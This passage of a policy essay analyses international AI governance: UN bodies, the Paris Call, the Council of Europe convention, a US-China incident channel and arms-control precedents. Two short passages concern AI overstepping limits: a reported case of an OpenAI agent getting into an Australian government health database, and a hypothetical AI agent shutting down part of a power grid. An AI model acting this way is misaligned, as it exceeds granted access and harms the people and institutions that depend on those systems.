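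A European bank could therefore keep using a restricted Chinese model over the internet, but might need Chinese permission for its supplier to install the model on the bank's own computers. Many banks prefer to use their own computers to keep customers' data in-house. Versions already published would remain available, while the terms for later ones could depend on a licence. The list of restricted technologies may still change, but until China adopts a final version, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

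The controls could also create a contradiction of the kind that American and European rules have so far avoided. If the Commission demanded technical details of a restricted Chinese model sold in Europe, the developer might need Beijing's permission to supply them. Without that permission, the developer would risk an EU ban by refusing and punishment in China by complying. A clause like California's, which lets developers withhold information that another law protects, would free the developer from this conflict but leave the Commission without the details. The alternative is for the governments to agree on what regulators may see, as in the dispute over audits.

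## Will the leading states bind themselves?

A developer facing conflicting Chinese and EU rules depends on the governments to resolve the conflict. So far governments have promised each other little about AI, and neither the United States nor China has accepted an international limit on how it develops the technology. Existing agreements range from UN resolutions, which are only recommendations, to a European convention that creates legal duties.

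### A forum for everyone

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The panel's 40 experts assess research on AI's effects and risks, but they don't write rules, and their mandate excludes military uses.

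The Assembly created both bodies by consensus in August 2025, so no government forced a vote. But that consensus was not a reliable sign of American support. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, the United States and Paraguay voted against (Associated Press, *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'*, 2026). Ukraine abstained because one of the experts was Russian (WTOP, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

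The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, reports more than 4,200 attendees from nearly 170 states, while Brookings reported 193 states. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI rules based on human rights law. Japan and the main group of developing countries did not mention human rights. Governments came closer to agreeing that every country should have access to AI.

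The two chairs published an 18-page summary in September. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) notes that universal participation makes the Dialogue legitimate but also makes it hard to agree on anything substantial. The next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, when the new chairs should work towards "common understandings". An outsider can therefore predict when governments will next talk, and roughly what about, but not what any of them will do.

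On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop a worldwide framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to hold governments to that deadline.

Within two days of his call, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, while the Russian state outlet behind Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) reports 42. The draft would affirm the UN's role in discussing civilian uses of AI in development, and it deals with support for the panel and the Dialogue.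 Delegations gave these reasons, according to EconoTimes:

| Delegation | Vote | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | For | Its draft would not duplicate existing processes |
| Mexico | For | Supported the draft, but wanted respect for the mandates of the panel and the Dialogue |
| Zambia | Abstained | Poorer countries had no secured funds to take a meaningful part in the next Dialogue |
| United States | Against | The draft favoured particular technologies and approaches |
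| European Union | Against | The draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy |
| Britain | Against | The draft had no consensus behind it |
| Canada, Australia and New Zealand | Against | Mainly procedural objections |

Most of these critics objected to the draft, not to the UN discussing AI, so the 57 votes against don't show that 57 countries oppose global rules. The 79 votes in favour are also weak evidence of support for such rules, because they came from only about two-fifths of the UN's members and committed nobody to limiting their AI. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December, but its approval would be only a recommendation. If such a mild text divides governments, they are unlikely to agree within a year on a strict, universal framework.

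### The Paris Call

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

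The testing promise adds little, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already pledged in September to admit outside evaluators. Each signer can also decide when testing is appropriate, and without a deadline it would be hard to show that a company had broken its word by 2028. The promise to share alerts may be more useful, because a signer that hid a serious incident would have trouble explaining itself if the public found out.

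Google and Meta had signed the White House Accord six weeks earlier, so a company's acceptance of one voluntary text is a poor guide to whether it will accept another. A French hospital also can't learn from the Call what would happen after a serious incident at Google.

### A convention with large exemptions

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Parties must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess risks, give people a way to seek a remedy for rights violations, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

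The convention's exemptions cover much of what worries defence planners and frontier developers. It excludes national defence, and parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still comply with international law. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. A country could therefore comply fully while a company on its territory trained a model of any size.

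Each party must declare whether it will apply the convention's duties to private companies that aren't acting for a public authority or take "other appropriate measures", and it may change its choice later. A bank with branches in two member countries might face binding duties in one and only guidance in the other.

Parties must report to a conference of all the parties on what they have done, first within two years of joining and regularly after that. No international court enforces the convention. Every party must accept an amendment, but any party can leave on about three months' notice.

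The convention enters into force three to four months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. It was not in force at the end of 2025. The Council of Europe publishes each ratification, so companies can know the starting date in advance. The EU, Britain and the United States signed on the first day, but signing doesn't oblige a country to carry out the convention's duties. The United States signed under President Biden, and the Trump administration's hostility to global governance makes US ratification unlikely. China took no part in the negotiations.

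### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping have met several times in 2026, and AI became part of their talks in September. American and Chinese officials first discussed AI during trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After a summit in Washington later that month, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. However, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs.

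*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' nearly identical statements. The White House wrote that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese government wrote "in November 2026". The American statement also uses Trump's preferred name for AI, "Super Intelligence", throughout. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on that term, but the Chinese statement uses "AI".

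Neither statement defines an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the public statements also don't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposes a more ambitious agenda in its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The two countries would first agree on grades of risk, then on which incidents they must report, how quickly, and what happens if a government fails to report one. California state senator Jerry McNerney told the account that cooperation might be slow at the federal level and that California could go first.

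It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November as planned. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders met on 19 November, but a Caixin opinion article published on 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month.

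Trump and Xi agreed at their Shenzhen meeting that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Caixin summarised Xi's message more broadly in a headline, writing that both countries should ensure AI always stays under human control.

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers far more operations but is vaguer. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it will work. Suppose an officer has one minute to approve a hundred targets that an AI system has chosen. A human is involved, but a defence planner can't tell whether either government would consider that enough.

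### What an incident channel can do

The closest precedent is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took many hours to arrive. In June 1963 their governments agreed to install a direct line, which carried text rather than speech. Text gave leaders time to think and translators time to avoid mistakes.

The line proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War. President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the scene were only going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

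An AI incident could cause similar confusion. Suppose an AI agent running in a Chinese data centre shuts down part of an American power grid, and officials in Washington initially see a 30 per cent chance that the shutdown was deliberate. They think China would send a prompt warning 80 per cent of the time after an accident, but would send a false warning as cover only 20 per cent of the time after a deliberate attack.

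The chance that the attack was deliberate falls to about 10 per cent if a warning arrives and rises to about 63 per cent if none does, because officials would have expected to hear about an accident. Once a channel exists, a government that leaves it unstaffed overnight may therefore be worse off than if it had never agreed to one, since its silence looks suspicious. If officials believe that an attacker would send a warning just as often as an honest government, they learn nothing from the message. Logs or other evidence that the Americans could check would make a warning more believable.

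Governments also have to answer each other's calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis begins. Regular contact would also help officials learn what the other side treats as serious.

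The channel leaves both countries free to develop whatever they like. It changes none of the payoffs in the game of racing and restraint, and it would help catch cheating only if a government reported its own. The hotline didn't slow the nuclear arms race either. The Soviet Union had roughly 4,000 nuclear warheads when the line opened and about 40,000 by the mid-1980s. The article in Caixin points out that reporting begins only after something has gone wrong, and suggests that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

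### Who should write the rules?

The United States and China also disagree about where governments should make such rules. On 23 September the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned there that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

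In 2024 the United States supported a General Assembly resolution on military AI. A year later it opposed a similar one because it feared a step towards a global governance regime, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi also opposed it. Other governments can be fairly sure that this administration will oppose anything like a world regulator, but much less sure about the next administration, since the American vote changed along with the president.

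Trump has also resisted binding limits that would involve only a few countries. When he and Xi agreed on the incident channel, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent similarly regards American companies' lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

China supports a much larger role for international bodies and has recently set up an organisation for international AI cooperation. According to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), a foreign reporter asked in September whether the incident channel meant that China was moving towards the narrower American approach. The foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, repeated the ministry's position that the UN should be the main channel for global AI governance. Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reports that he also said China was willing to keep talking to the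 United States.

China's support for these bodies is weak evidence that it would obey strict rules. China risks little by favouring a strong institution that the United States will probably block, and it may prefer a forum where developing countries have most of the votes to one led by the United States. Letting foreign inspectors into its data centres would be stronger evidence. The Security Council could in principle impose binding rules on every country, but China and the United States can each veto them.

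Smaller states fear that others will make the rules without them. In the UN committee, Cuba argued that developing countries need a meaningful role in creating AI and setting the rules for it. At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries basic computing power. Interest in AI has grown. In 2026, 128 of the 194 delegations in the General Assembly's annual debate mentioned it, up from five in 2022, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026).

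These states have practical reasons to want a say. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. A channel between the United States and China would not have warned Australia. A treaty between the two powers could protect Australia and Barbados from much greater dangers. But if only they could amend it, as under the draft by Scher and colleagues, all other states would have to plan around decisions they had no part in.

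### What rivals have signed before

Rival states can still agree to binding limits. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the 1963 nuclear test ban less than seven weeks after agreeing on the hotline. In 1972, while backing opposite sides in Vietnam, they limited missile defences and froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers. In 1987 they agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and to let each other's inspectors verify the destruction.

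But the two governments chose limits that they could check and that still let them develop their weapons. Each could detect most forbidden tests from outside the other's territory and count missile launchers by satellite. Both went on to carry out hundreds of underground tests, which the ban allowed, and after 1972 both put more warheads on each missile. A signature was a much less reliable guarantee where neither could check compliance. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme.

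The United States and the Soviet Union did not limit long-range nuclear missiles until 23 years after the first Soviet bomb test, when their forces were roughly equal. The United States and China may not have that much time to agree on limits for AI, and they are not equally matched.

A gap between the leading states makes agreement difficult. Suppose the largest American training run uses 90 units of computation, the largest Chinese run uses 45, and both double every six months, so the United States is six months ahead. If the two countries agree on a cap of 100 units, American developers reach it in about a month and Chinese developers in about seven. This cap would remove the whole American lead, so Washington has good reason to reject it. If both countries instead freeze at their present levels, the United States can go on using twice as much computation as China for as long as the agreement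 lasts, so Beijing has good reason to reject the freeze.

Negotiators could seek a compromise. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan to a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. The ratio made agreement possible, but many Japanese naval officers resented it, and Japan eventually left the treaty. Governments that feared losing control of AI might care less about who leads, but neither Trump's remarks about guardrails nor Bessent's about the American lead suggest that this fear guides American policy.

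An early step in the staged plan by Scher and colleagues is advance notice of large training runs. This would be easier to accept than a cap, because it would let the United States keep its lead and China keep trying to catch up. There is a Cold War precedent in the 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile. Trump and Xi could discuss the idea when they meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
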